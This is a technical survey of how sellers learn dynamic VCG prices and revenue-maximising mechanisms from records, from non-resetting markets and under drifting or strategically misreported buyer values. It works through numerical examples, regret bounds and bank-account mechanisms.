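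Adding functions to the class makes realizability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the class must also contain the function that each new one implies one step earlier. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that realizability alone isn't enough to learn efficiently from records.

If the class fits imperfectly, some error remains however many records the seller has. One term in the bounds of Lyu and colleagues grows as the cube root of the best available approximation's mean squared error, so an error of 0.001 enters as 0.1.

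### Who pays for the uncertainty?

The seller with records charges agent i F₋ᵢ − G₋ᵢ, just as a seller who explores does. Here F₋ᵢ is the seller's estimate of the most the other agents could get without agent i, and G₋ᵢ is her estimate of what they get under the chosen policy.

Pessimism alone doesn't determine how to estimate this difference, because a low estimate of F reduces the price while a low estimate of G raises it. Suppose the records show that for the brand, F is between 18 and 22 and G is between 4 and 6. The true values are 20 and 5, and the brand's slots are worth 16 to it on average.

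| Estimate of F | Estimate of G | Price | Brand's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 18 | High, 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Low, 18 | Low, 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Correct, 20 | Correct, 5 | 15 | 1 |
| High, 22 | High, 6 | 16 | 0 |
| High, 22 | Low, 4 | 18 | −2 |

When F is low and G is high, the seller bears the uncertainty, and the brand never pays too much as long as the ranges are right. A high F and a low G shift the uncertainty to the brand, which would do better to stay away here.

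If both estimates are low, the price may be too low or too high, so either side may lose. The price of 14 is too low, but if the range for F were only 19.5 to 20.5, the price would be 19.5 − 4 = 15.5, which is too high.

Lyu and colleagues leave the choice to the seller. They suggest that a seller who allocates public goods should bear the uncertainty, while a profit-maximising company would prefer its customers to bear it. The choice matters because a seller who can no longer learn repeats the same error in every episode. At a price of 12, she gives up 3,000 over 1,000 episodes.

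### The guarantees

Lyu and colleagues prove bounds for welfare, each agent's payoff, the seller's payoff, individual rationality and truthfulness. With good coverage and a class of functions that fits exactly, all five bounds shrink as K^(-1/3). The table shows which policies the records have to cover for each bound. A "learned" policy is one the seller computed from the records.

| Bound | If prices favour agents (low F, high G) | If prices favour the seller (high F, low G) |
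|---|---|---|
| Welfare | Efficient policy | Efficient policy |
| An agent's payoff | Efficient policy | Efficient policy, learned policy, her learned counterfactual policy |
| Seller's payoff | Learned policy, every agent's true and learned counterfactual policies | Every agent's true and learned counterfactual policies |
| An agent's individual rationality | Efficient policy, her true and learned counterfactual policies | The same, and the learned policy |
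| An agent's truthfulness | Efficient policy, the policy learned from her false reports | Efficient policy, the policy learned from her honest reports |

If prices favour agents, pricing errors can only help an agent, so her payoff can fall short only because the seller allocates badly. The records then don't need to cover any counterfactual policy. A remark in the paper links the best bound for agents to a high F, but the detailed theorem obtains it with a low F and a high G.

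The seller's payoff depends on the accuracy of all n prices, so its bound adds up n errors. But if prices favour the seller, this bound doesn't require the records to cover the efficient policy. Suppose the platform wrongly gives the hotel both slots, for a total value of 20 instead of 21, but estimates everything else correctly. Its revenue rises from 18.5 to 20.5. The hotel pays 19.5, and the bakery pays 21 − 20 = 1 because the others would have had 21 under the efficient policy. The bakery pays without getting a slot, so a bad allocation can violate individual rationality even if the seller makes no other mistake.

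The bounds on individual rationality and truthfulness hold even if the other agents lie. An agent can't influence her own F, because the seller computes it without her reports, so only errors in the policy and in G can make lying profitable. If the seller uses a high G, a false report might lead to a policy with few records, where G is far too high and the liar's price is far too low. If the seller uses a low G, honest agents may pay too much when their reports lead to such a policy.

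*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) has a similar result for a single allocation. The error in what the mechanism has learned limits how much an agent can gain by giving untruthful feedback, whatever feedback the others give.

The theorem of Lyu and colleagues has large constants. With three firms, two steps per episode and a gain of at most 1 per firm per step, total value never exceeds 6. Even if the records come from the efficient policy, the class of functions fits perfectly and its size adds nothing to the error, a seller who wants 95% confidence needs more than 800 million episodes to bring the welfare bound down to 6. The true error may be much smaller than the bound.

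### Can the error shrink faster?

If 10,000 episodes give an error of 0.1 and the error shrinks as K^(-1/3), where K is the number of episodes, the seller needs 10 million episodes for an error of 0.01. At K^(-1/2), she would need 1 million.

The average loss of a seller who explores falls at the same slow rate because she has to give up value to collect data. When a seller learns from records instead, the slow rate comes from how Lyu and colleagues set the weight λ on the penalty. A larger λ magnifies the noise in the records, which causes an error of about λ/K. A smaller λ lets estimates depart from the records, and the proof allows for an error of about 1/√λ. Leaving out other factors, the two errors are equal when λ = K^(2/3), and both are then K^(-1/3). With a million episodes, λ is 10,000 and each error is 0.01.

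In the example with a single decision, however, the estimate departed from the average by 1/(2λw), which shrinks as 1/λ, not 1/√λ. The proof gives a looser bound than necessary because it doesn't fully use the fact that the penalty also grows as the estimate departs further. Nguyen-Tang and Arora account for this. Their bound for a slightly refined version of the same method balances λ/K against C/λ, where C is their own measure of coverage. With good coverage, the best λ is about √K and the error falls as K^(-1/2). With a million episodes, λ is about 1,000 and the error is about 0.001.

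Xie and colleagues had already reached K^(-1/2) in 2021, but their method searches through every function consistent with the data, which is usually too slow to run. Lyu and colleagues built on the version that Xie and colleagues could approximate in practice, which had the slower rate.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora study a single reward function, without prices. The seller could use their method to choose the allocation, which only involves maximising total reward, but the method requires a stricter form of completeness. The price estimates come from the same kind of penalised calculation, so a similar proof might work for them. But Lyu's dissertation, from March 2024, still gives K^(-1/3) for the whole mechanism, and nobody appears to have proved a faster rate for VCG prices since. Leon and Etesami, who cite this work, study a seller who can keep learning from a live market.

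### How the records came about

Lyu and colleagues assume that the recorded episodes are independent and come from one fixed policy. Real platforms adjust their policies as results come in, so earlier results affect which actions are recorded later. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for this and still obtain K^(-1/2), but again only for a single reward function.

The method also relies on reward functions staying the same from episode to episode, so old records are useful only if they still describe today's agents. If each episode lasts two days and they run one after another, 10,000 records would take about 55 years to collect, and few firms' values stay the same for that long. An advertising exchange that runs thousands of auctions an hour is a more plausible user.

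The guarantees are what Lyu's dissertation calls *ex ante*. They average over both the random choice of policy and future events, so an agent may still lose much more in an episode that goes badly.

The bounds on welfare and payoffs also assume that the recorded reports were honest. Reports made under an older mechanism may not be, even if nobody meant to deceive the new one. When the platform held repeated second-price auctions, the hotel bid 11.5 for a first slot worth 10 to it, because winning would also have kept the brand unknown. Suppose the platform now treats that bid as the hotel's value and gets everything else right. It estimates that the hotel would gain 21.5 from both slots without the brand, and charges the brand 21.5 − 5 = 16.5. The brand's slots are worth only 16 to it on average, so it loses 0.5 per episode.

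The truthfulness guarantee doesn't cover this case either. It compares honest reports with reports from a fixed false reward function, while the recorded states and actions stay the same. In an auction, a different bid can change who wins, which changes the states and actions that appear in the records. Lyu and colleagues leave dishonest training data to future work.

Research on corrupted records partly helps. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) allows an adversary to alter any record, and its algorithm gives less weight to uncertain records. If the seller knows the total amount of corruption ζ, and rewards and transitions are linear in d features, the corruption adds an error of order ζ·d/K, where K is the number of episodes. A few lies matter less as records accumulate. But if a firm exaggerates by the same amount in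 every episode, ζ grows in proportion to K and the added error does not shrink.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a method whose error grows as the square root of the fraction of corrupted data when the records cover only some policies. With 1% of the data corrupted, the square root is 0.1, so even a few false records can do a lot of damage. Such methods protect the choice of a policy for one reward function. To get reliable VCG prices, a seller would also have to protect her estimates of what the other agents could gain if each agent were absent, and a rival can raise those estimates without changing the allocation.

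## What if the market never resets or values drift without a fixed law?

The methods for learning VCG prices from new episodes and from old records both assume that the market keeps returning to the same starting state, but many markets never restart. For example, if advertising makes a shoe brand famous in March, the brand is still famous in April. The methods also assume that one law governs the market while the seller collects data, but a firm's values may drift in ways that no law describes.

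Leon and Etesami study a market that never resets, but they still assume that buyers' values change according to a fixed law. Other researchers drop the fixed law, but mostly by assuming that buyers don't lie.

### VCG prices for a market that keeps running

Leon and Etesami measure a policy's value by its long-run average total reward per round, because there is no episode over which to add up rewards.

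Suppose the platform sells one slot a day, which is still worth 10 to the hotel and 7 or 18 to the shoe brand, depending on whether the brand is known. A known brand can now be forgotten. If the brand has the slot today, it is known tomorrow with probability 1/2. If not, word of mouth makes it known tomorrow with probability 1/10.

| Policy | Share of days the brand is known | Average total value |
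|---|---|---|
| Always serve the hotel | 10% | 10 |
| Serve the firm with the higher value that day | 17% | 11.3 |
| Always serve the brand | 50% | 12.5 |

Always serving the brand is efficient. Without the brand, the hotel would gain 10 a day, and with it the hotel gains nothing, so the brand pays 10 a day. The brand loses 3 on each day it is unknown and gains 8 on each day it is known, for an average gain of 2.5 a day.

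The seller can find the best policy by working with long-run frequencies. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of all rounds in which the state is s and the seller chooses allocation a. The average value of a policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a) times the total reward in each case. The shares must add up to one, and the market must enter each state as often as it leaves it. In the example, this means that

share of days known = ½ · (share of days the brand has the slot) + 1/10 · (share of days it does not)

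All these conditions are linear, so the seller can find the best shares with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The shares also determine the policy. In state s, she chooses a with probability ρ(s, a) divided by the total share of state s.

Leon and Etesami assume that bidders learn their values only by receiving goods, so they can't submit their reward functions at the start. If they could, and the seller knew the law, truthful reporting would be a dominant strategy, as in the version with episodes. Instead, in each round, the seller observes the state, then chooses an allocation and prices. Each bidder receives a reward that varies at random around a fixed average, pays, and reports the reward. The paper calls this report a bid, but it comes after the allocation, so a lie can affect only later rounds.

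### Waiting, charging and updating

When the platform switches from the hotel to the brand, the first few days still reflect the old policy, so the seller must wait to judge the new one. A lying bidder can also do more damage than in a market that restarts, because the seller may take a long time to notice that the lies have led her into a bad state.

Leon and Etesami's algorithm divides time into episodes, which are the periods between updates. The market continues from one episode to the next without resetting. Each episode has two phases, and the seller keeps the same policy in both.

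She begins with a mixing phase of log k/(αS) rounds, in which she charges nothing. S is the number of states, and α is a lower limit on the probability of moving from any state to any other in one round. Each round multiplies the distance from the long-run frequencies by at most 1 − αS. She then charges her computed prices during a stationary phase of

max(4, √k) · log(ASk/ζ) / (αδ)

rounds. A is the number of possible allocations, ζ sets how often the guarantees may fail, and δ controls exploration. In the example, α is 0.1, and S and A are both 2. If δ is 0.01 and ζ is 0.05, the hundredth episode has 23 free rounds and about 90,000 charged ones. Even the first episode has about 17,500 rounds, which would take 48 years at one slot a day. An advertising exchange could run them in a few hours.

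The seller considers only policies under which every combination of state and allocation makes up at least a share δ of all rounds, so she keeps trying every allocation in every state. This gives her evidence about the counterfactual policies that determine prices and prevents an agent who lies from keeping part of the market out of her data for long.

At the end of each episode, the seller computes a range for every transition probability and every bidder's average reward. She then solves n + 1 linear programs. The first finds the policy with the highest total value, using the top of each reward range and the most favourable transition probabilities within their ranges. The other n repeat this calculation, each leaving out a different bidder. As with recorded data, she can set the price estimates to favour either side. In the main version they favour her, so bidders tend to pay slightly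 too much.

### What the bounds promise

Let ε be the average loss that the seller accepts, for each bidder, as the cost of exploring forever. If all bidders are honest, welfare regret after T rounds is at most of order

n · (εT + α^(−4/3) · δ^(−1/3) · S^(−1/2) · T^(2/3))

with high probability, ignoring logarithms. The bounds for the seller and for the bidders as a group are n times as large. If ε stays fixed, the average welfare loss does not go to zero but to something of order nε.

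An honest bidder's average utility is at least zero in the long run, whatever the others do. Her average gain from lying also goes to zero, but only if the other bidders' strategies are stationary, meaning that each of their reports comes from a fixed distribution that depends only on the state and the allocation. For example, this condition allows a hotel to always claim 2 more than it gained, but not to start exaggerating after losing ten slots in a row. The result covers any lie by the bidder herself, including lies that respond to past prices. In the market with restarts, the guarantee covered only lies that follow a fixed false reward function.

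The assumption about the market is strong, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other in a single round, whatever the seller does. A brand that can become known only through advertising violates this, which is why the example included word of mouth. So does a brand that has to become familiar before it can become famous. With 1,000 states, α is at most 0.001, so α^(−4/3) is at least 10,000. The seller must also know a lower limit on α to set the lengths of the two phases, but she needs to know nothing else about the law.

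### Is the rate really T^(2/3)?

Leon and Etesami state that if the seller knows T, she can set ε to order T^(−1/3) and achieve regret of order T^(2/3), which would match the lower bound for learning VCG prices in simpler settings. With this choice, εT is of order T^(2/3). But the other term contains δ, which depends on ε because a seller willing to lose less value has to explore less.

This dependence comes from a lemma in Etesami's *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022). Its proof shows that a suitable δ exists for every ε but gives no formula relating the two.

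Neither paper contains the following calculation. In the example, the seller has to give the hotel at least a share δ of all days in each of the two states. The best average value is then 12.5 − 13.8δ, so to lose no more than ε, she needs δ to be at most ε/13.8. In general, a δ proportional to ε is also enough. If the seller chose allocations at random, every combination of state and allocation would make up at least α/A of all rounds. If she mixes a share θ of this behaviour into the best frequencies, each combination makes up at least θα/A of all rounds, and her average reward falls by at most θ times the highest possible reward per round.

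With δ proportional to ε and all other factors left out, the bound becomes

εT + ε^(−1/3) · T^(2/3)

The stated bound doesn't imply the claimed rate of T^(2/3). If ε is T^(−1/3), the second term grows as T^(7/9). The best choice is ε = T^(−1/4), which makes both terms grow as T^(3/4). Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32,000, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3).

The claim still appears to be correct, because the proof is looser than it needs to be in two places. It counts only one visit to each combination of state and allocation per episode, although the stationary phase is long enough for about √k visits. After k episodes, the seller has about k^(3/2) observations of each combination instead of k. The lemma on mixing also gives a distance from the long-run frequencies of 2/√k, while the length of the mixing phase in fact guarantees 2/k. With both corrections, the bound is roughly

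εT + √(T/δ)

and setting ε and δ to order T^(−1/3) makes both terms T^(2/3).

### When purchases move the market

A seller who posts prices faces a similar problem if each purchase changes later demand. *Pricing Today, Shaping Tomorrow* (2026) studies a market that never restarts and whose state changes according to one set of probabilities after a purchase and another after a refusal. The seller has to learn both sets. The paper calls the effect of a purchase on expected future revenue the "purchase shadow". If the shadow is b and a buyer accepts price p with probability D(p), the seller should choose p to maximise D(p)·(p + b).

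Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1. A seller who ignored the future would charge 0.5. If each purchase raises future revenue by 0.2, she should charge 0.4. Buyers in this model buy whenever the price is no higher than their value, so they never refuse to buy in order to change the state.

### A value that moves a little each round

Without a fixed law, the seller needs some other limit on how values change. Paes Leme and colleagues assume that the buyer's value, which lies between 0 and 1, moves by at most c per round. The seller posts a price each round and sees only whether the buyer accepts. She loses a little revenue if her price is slightly below the value, but the whole sale if it is slightly above.

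If the seller knows c, she can keep a range that is certain to contain the value and widen it by c at both ends after every round. She first narrows the range to a width of about √c by repeatedly charging the midpoint. She then charges the bottom of the range for 1/√c rounds, which guarantees a sale each time, before narrowing the range again. With c = 0.0001, she searches until the range is 0.01 wide and then sells for 100 rounds, during which the range widens to 0.03.

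The length of these phases balances two losses. With m rounds between searches, the seller loses about 1/m per round from searching and about cm from outdated prices. The two are equal when m = 1/√c, so the average loss per round is of order √c. This loss does not shrink over time because the value keeps moving, so total regret is proportional to T.

No algorithm can achieve a better rate. Suppose the value starts each phase of 1/√c rounds at about 1/2, and a single coin toss decides whether it rises or falls by c every round of that phase. If the seller's prices are low enough to sell even when the value falls, the buyer always accepts and the seller never learns which way the value is moving. If it is rising, she loses about 1 over the phase. If she ever charges more than the value would be if it were falling, she risks losing a sale worth about 1/2. She therefore loses a roughly constant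 amount in every phase.

If the seller only wanted her price to be close to the value, whether above or below, she could keep the average error at order c by charging the midpoint in every round. With c = 0.0001, √c is 100 times c, and this gap arises entirely because overpricing costs her much more than underpricing.

The seller does better if the value moves at random and is equally likely, on average, to go up or down. Over m rounds, the value then typically moves by c√m instead of cm, so she can wait c^(−2/3) rounds between searches. The average loss falls to order c^(2/3), which is again the best possible rate. However, the algorithm sets its price below the last known range by a safety margin of 4c^(2/3)·√log(1/c). With c = 0.0001, this margin is 0.026, so she gains little over the more cautious algorithm unless c is smaller.

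Paes Leme and colleagues prove that a seller who does not know c can achieve the same rates, up to logarithms. She starts with a guess of 1/T and doubles it whenever the buyer's behaviour contradicts it. If the buyer refuses a price at the bottom of the range, the value has fallen faster than the seller assumed. A value that has risen too fast is harder to notice because the buyer keeps accepting, so the seller charges the top of the range in one randomly chosen round of each phase. If the buyer accepts that price, the guess was too low. Paes Leme and colleagues also allow the limit c to shrink over time, as it might for a buyer who is gradually learning what a product is worth to her. The seller then also halves her guess after a long enough period without contradictions, and the average limit replaces c in the rates.

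### How much old data to keep

Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's variation budget V limits only the total change over all rounds, so it allows sudden jumps that a limit on each round's change would rule out.

Old data are as useful as new data when values follow a fixed law, but they can mislead the seller when values drift. If buyers valued an item at 0.9 for 900 rounds and have valued it at 0.5 for the last 100, the average over all 1,000 rounds is 0.86, and nobody will buy at a price close to that. The seller should discard old data at some point, but if she does so too often, she spends all her time searching for the right price.

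Suppose she restarts every m rounds, and each restart costs about 1 in lost revenue. If the value rises by x just after a restart, her price may be x too low for the next m rounds. A total movement of V can therefore cost her up to Vm. Her total loss is about

T/m + Vm

which is smallest when m = √(T/V). With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5, the best window is about 45 rounds.

| Rounds between restarts | Cost of restarts | Cost of outdated prices | Total |
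|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 45 | 222 | 225 | 447 |
| 200 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

Falling values need a different remedy, because even a tiny fall can turn a sale into a refusal. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam have the seller restart at once whenever a buyer refuses a price that should have been safe. She also sets her price a small margin below the lowest value she considers possible, so the value must fall by more than that margin to cause such a refusal. A margin of √(V/T), about 0.022 here, would cost her 224 over 10,000 rounds and limit these refusals to about 224.

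When all buyers look alike to the seller, regret is of order √(TV), ignoring logarithms. If a value moves by c every round, the variation budget V is cT and regret is of order T√c, the rate Paes Leme and colleagues found. No algorithm can do better. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) gives a simple argument for the mirror image of this problem, in which a bidder has to outbid rivals whose highest bid drifts. In each batch of H rounds, that bid jumps by 1/H at a random moment. A bidder who bids low loses an auction worth about 1 when the jump comes, and one who bids higher overpays by 1/H in every round before it. The bidder therefore loses a constant amount in each batch. The budget allows batches as short as √(T/V) rounds, so total regret is of order √(TV).

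If buyers differ in features that the seller can observe, she has to learn a list of d weights that drift. Small changes in the weights can cause large errors in her estimates. Suppose one buyer's value is w₁ and a very similar buyer's is 0.995w₁ + 0.1w₂. If w₁ moves by 0.01 between the two sales, a seller who assumes w₁ stayed the same will misjudge w₂ by about 0.1. Feng and Rezaeimoghadam's algorithm keeps several sets of possible weights, each allowing for a different amount of drift. The seller keeps exploring as long as any set in use leaves too much uncertainty, and otherwise bases her price on the smallest set. Regret is then of order d² + d^(3/2)·√(TV), again ignoring logarithms.

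### Noisy demand and sudden changes

In these models, a refusal means the value is below the price. If purchases also depend on chance, the seller needs many observations to tell that demand has changed. The regret from learning a good price over a window of m rounds is then about √m instead of a constant, so total regret is roughly T/√m + Vm. With the same 10,000 rounds and budget of 5, the best window rises from 45 rounds to about 100, and regret grows as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

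*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) achieves this rate without knowing V. The seller regularly tests whether recent purchases fit the demand she estimated from earlier ones. She runs these tests over short periods to catch sudden shocks and over long periods to catch gradual trends. She discards her data and restarts when she detects a change, rather than on a schedule.

This method also works better when changes are rare. If demand is constant except for a few jumps that divide time into s periods, regret is of order √(sT). With a single jump of size 1 in 10,000 rounds, √(sT) is 141, while V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) is 464. Earlier methods required the seller to know whether to expect jumps or gradual drift. Those for gradual drift also required her to know V, while those for jumps assumed that the jumps were large and far apart. Jiang and Zhao prove that their rates are the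 best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for both kinds of change.

These figures are not directly comparable with those for values without noise. Jiang and Zhao measure regret against the best expected revenue under current demand, while Feng and Rezaeimoghadam measure it against the buyers' full value, which no seller could collect if part of that value were random.

### Drift and strategic buyers together

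All these pricing results assume that buyers never refuse a good offer to get a better one later. This assumption matters a great deal when the same buyer returns every round. Suppose her value is always 0.8 and the seller, who wrongly thinks it may drift, uses the algorithm of Paes Leme and colleagues with c = 0.0001. The first two prices are 0.5 and about 0.25. If the buyer refuses both, she gives up 0.85, and the seller concludes that her value is below about 0.25. Even if she is honest from then on, the price can rise by only 0.0001 per round and takes at least 5,500 rounds to reach 0.8. She gains about 1,500 in that time, compared with less than 200 if she had been honest throughout.

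A better algorithm can't fully solve this problem if the buyer is as patient as the seller. Amin and colleagues showed that a fully patient buyer can cause regret proportional to T even when her value never changes. A constant value satisfies every limit on drift, so their result still applies when drift is limited.

Recent work on strategic buyers generally assumes that the way they value goods is fixed. In *SALE* (2026), buyers may misreport their features, but the weights that turn features into values never change. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (2026) considers an impatient buyer with a single value that stays the same over time.

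Some older guarantees allow for more change but require more information or provide less revenue. *Robust Repeated Auctions under Heterogeneous Buyer Behavior* (2018) describes a 2017 mechanism for a seller who learns the distribution of a buyer's values one round at a time and knows nothing about future distributions. The mechanism is incentive compatible and earns at least a fifth of what the best mechanism could earn with full knowledge of the future.

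Another approach replaces the known law with forecasts and makes assumptions about how the agent learns. In *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara and colleagues, 2020), the principal, who plays the seller's role, forecasts the state of nature in each round and chooses the policy that would be best if both sides believed the forecast. *Efficient Prior-Free Mechanisms for No-Regret Agents* (Collina, Roth and Shao, 2023) makes this practical when there are many possible states. The states may follow any sequence, and the agent may look ahead. But the guarantee requires, for example, that she has no swap regret, meaning that she could not have done noticeably better by consistently replacing one of her actions with another. It also applies to uncertain states of nature, not to values that only the agent ever observes.

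| What changes | Are agents strategic? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A public state under one unknown law, with no restart | Yes, if the others' strategies are stationary | Average gain from lying goes to zero (Leon and Etesami) |
| Random noise, within known limits | Yes, but impatient | Regret of order T^(2/3) against a cautious benchmark (Golrezaei and colleagues) |
| The distribution of values, which the seller learns each round | Yes | A fifth of the best revenue (the 2017 mechanism) |
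| States of nature, in any way | Yes, but they must learn well | Low regret for the principal (Collina and colleagues) |
| The value, by at most c per round | No | Average loss of order √c (Paes Leme and colleagues) |
| Values, within a total budget V | No | Regret of order √(TV) (Feng and Rezaeimoghadam) |
| Noisy demand, by jumps or drift | No | Regret of order √(sT) or V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) (Jiang and Zhao) |

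No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a limit on drift with impatient buyers who lie to influence later prices. The usual defences against lying conflict with those against drift. In a run of 10,000 episodes with a discount factor of 0.9, the buffer periods that Ai and colleagues use against lies each last about 262 episodes. But with a variation budget of 5 over 10,000 rounds, data are out of date after about 45. A shorter wait might be enough for very impatient buyers. A gain that comes 45 rounds later is worth less than 1% of an immediate one with a discount factor of 0.9, but 64% with a discount factor of 0.99.

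## Can revenue be maximised and learned if no buyer may end with a loss?

A seller who knows how values evolve can earn more by charging in advance, through entry fees, options and non-refundable tickets. Some customers then end up worse off than if they hadn't signed, and many sellers can't offer such contracts. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2020), in *Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design*, note that most internet advertising contracts let buyers cap what they pay for any item. Ashlagi, Daskalakis and Haghpanah (2016), in *Sequential Mechanisms with ex-post Participation Guarantees*, cite a 2011 European Union law that lets online shoppers return goods free of charge. Under such rules, the seller needs a mechanism that is individually rational ex post, meaning that no honest buyer ends with an overall loss.

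Suppose a seller has one item to sell on each of two days. The buyer values each item at 1 or 2, with equal chance and independently of the other, and she learns her second value only on day two. An item always sells at a price of 1 and sells half the time at a price of 2, so separate daily prices earn at most 1 a day, or 2 in total. If the seller instead charges 1 for the first item and sells the second in advance for 1.5, the seller earns 2.5. But a buyer who turns out to value both items at 1 pays 2.5 for goods worth 2 to her.

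The seller can earn more than 2 without causing any losses by linking the two prices:

| Value reported on day one | Price on day one | Price on day two | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

This scheme earns 2.25 on average, and an honest buyer never pays more for an item than it is worth to her. An honest buyer whose first value is 1 gains nothing. If she reports 2 instead, she loses 1 on day one and gains 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on average on day two, so she still gains nothing on average. A buyer whose first value is 2 gains an average of 1 either way, on day two if she is honest and on day one if she reports 1. Honesty is therefore optimal for both, though neither would lose on average by lying.

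The buyer admits to a high value in return for a discount on the second item. The discount is worth 1 to her but costs the seller only 0.5, because the second item always sells at the lower price, instead of selling half the time.

### A balance instead of a history

With many periods, the seller could make each price depend on every past report, but the number of possible histories soon becomes unmanageable. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal dynamic mechanisms with ex-post IR via bank accounts*, replace the history with a single number, the buyer's balance, which starts at zero. Each period of a bank account mechanism has three steps:

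1. Before the buyer reports her value, the seller charges her an amount s and deducts it from the balance. This "spend" depends only on the balance and can't exceed it.
2. The seller runs a one-period mechanism, whose prices may also depend on the balance.
3. The seller adds a deposit d to the balance, which is at most what the buyer gained in step 2.

The new balance is the old one minus s plus d. The buyer keeps the deposit rather than paying it to the seller, and the balance records how much the seller can still charge her in advance without leaving her with an overall loss.

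In the two-day example, the seller sells the first item at a price of 1. A buyer who values it at 2 gains 1, which the seller records as a deposit.

| Balance on day two | Charge in advance | Price of the second item | Buyer's expected gain on day two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The total payments are the same as in the linked scheme, but the buyer with the higher first value pays part of her bill a day later. If her second value is 1, she loses 0.5 on day two but still gains 0.5 overall. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that a seller can always move payments earlier, as the linked scheme does, so that an honest buyer doesn't lose in any period.

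Honesty is optimal under two conditions. The one-period mechanism must be truthful at every balance, and the buyer's expected gain after the advance charge must be the same at every balance. For any two balances b and b′, this means that

s(b) − s(b′) = E[gain in step 2 at balance b] − E[gain in step 2 at balance b′]

A buyer who pays a higher advance charge therefore gets terms that are better by the same amount on average. Her report can affect later periods only through the balance, and she has no reason to prefer one balance to another, so she only has to consider the current sale. The *Supplement to "Non-Clairvoyant Dynamic Mechanism Design"* (Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2020) states this as a stronger form of truthfulness, in which honesty maximises the buyer's utility in each period separately. The buyer can't end with a loss, because every advance charge comes out of earlier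 deposits, which never exceed her earlier gains.

A seller loses no revenue by using only bank accounts if values are independent from period to period and she knows their distributions. Suppose two histories leave the buyer with the same expected total gain, but the seller can expect to earn 5 from then on after one and 4 after the other. She could continue in the more profitable way after both. The buyer's expected total gain would stay the same, so the buyer's incentives would not change. Mirrokni and colleagues apply this replacement period by period until all histories with the same expected gain lead to the same continuation, so the seller needs to keep track of only that one number.

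### How much can the seller gain by linking sales?

Linking raises revenue by an eighth in the two-day example, but the increase can be far larger. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two items. The first is worth 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on up to 2^n, and otherwise nothing. The second follows the same pattern up to 2^N, where N = 2^n, so its average value is N. Any single price for either item earns less than 2.

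The seller asks the buyer for her value for the first item, charges her the reported amount r for it, and gives her the second item free with probability r/N. The buyer pays r today and expects to get back r/N · N = r in value tomorrow, so she has no reason to lie. The seller collects the full value of the first item, which is n on average. With n = 10, the seller earns 10 on average, while pricing the items separately earns less than 4.

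The values in this example are extreme. With n = 10, the second item is worth 1,024 on average and might be worth 2^1,024. Mirrokni and colleagues give a milder example, in which the chance that an item is worth at least v is 1/v for every v from 1 to some maximum. Every price in this range earns 1 a day on average, so with a maximum of a million, separate prices earn 2 over two days, while the best bank account mechanism earns more than 4.6. When values on the two days are independent, the advantage over separate prices in these examples grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the highest value. Papadimitriou and colleagues show that it can grow as the square root of the logarithm when today's value helps to predict tomorrow's, and that it never grows faster than the logarithm.

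These gains depend on an earlier sale to charge against. If the seller in the two-day example had only the second item, she would earn 1.5 by selling it in advance but only 1 if the buyer must never lose. Ashlagi and colleagues describe a 2015 result by Krähmer and Strausz about a single item whose buyer learns her value in stages. If the buyer must never end with a loss, the seller's best mechanism in their setting is static, meaning it doesn't ask for the buyer's information in stages, so contracting early has no advantage over waiting.

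Refund rights have this effect in the airline example. The airline earned $550 per potential customer by selling non-refundable tickets for $600 and refundable ones for $1,000. If everyone has a right to a full refund, business travellers also buy the $600 ticket and return it when their trip falls through. The airline then earns only $450 per potential customer, the same as if it had waited to sell.

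Early contracts sometimes keep their value, however. *The Scope of Sequential Screening with Ex-Post Participation Constraints* (Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub, 2020) shows exactly when the seller should post one price and when she should still separate buyers by their early information, using a menu of quantities.

### Finding the best mechanism

Ashlagi and colleagues find the optimal mechanism by working backwards from the last period. In the two-day example, let W(u) be the highest total value the seller can create on day two if she has promised the buyer an expected gain of u that day. If u is 0, she has to charge 2 and sells only half the time, so W is 1. If u is at least 0.5, she can sell every time, so W is 1.5. She keeps W(u) − u, which is 1 for promises of up to 0.5 and 1.5 − u for larger ones.

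They also prove that the seller can charge the buyer the full value of what she gets in every period except possibly the last. Suppose a buyer who reports a first value of 1 gets the first item with probability x. A buyer whose value is 2 could gain x by making the same report, so the seller has to promise her at least x on day two. Expected revenue is then

½·(x + 1) + ½·(2 + W(x) − x)

This is 2 + x/2 when x is below 0.5, and 2.25 for any x from 0.5 to 1, so the linked scheme, which has x = 1, is optimal.

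With more periods, the seller repeats this calculation backwards, using each period's function in the calculation for the period before. She needs to carry only one number forward, as in a bank account mechanism. *Sequential Mechanisms with Ex Post Individual Rationality*, the 2022 journal article on the same problem, also considers bundles and finds that the seller can decide the allocation of each product as soon as the buyer learns her value for it.

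Both research teams give algorithms that come within any chosen error of the best revenue, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Ashlagi and colleagues also show that choosing at random between two simpler mechanisms guarantees half of the optimal revenue. One charges the best separate price in each period, and the other allocates with a probability that depends only on past reports. But if the relationship never ends and allocations depend only on the latest two reports, with the same rule in every period, the seller earns no more than she would with separate prices.

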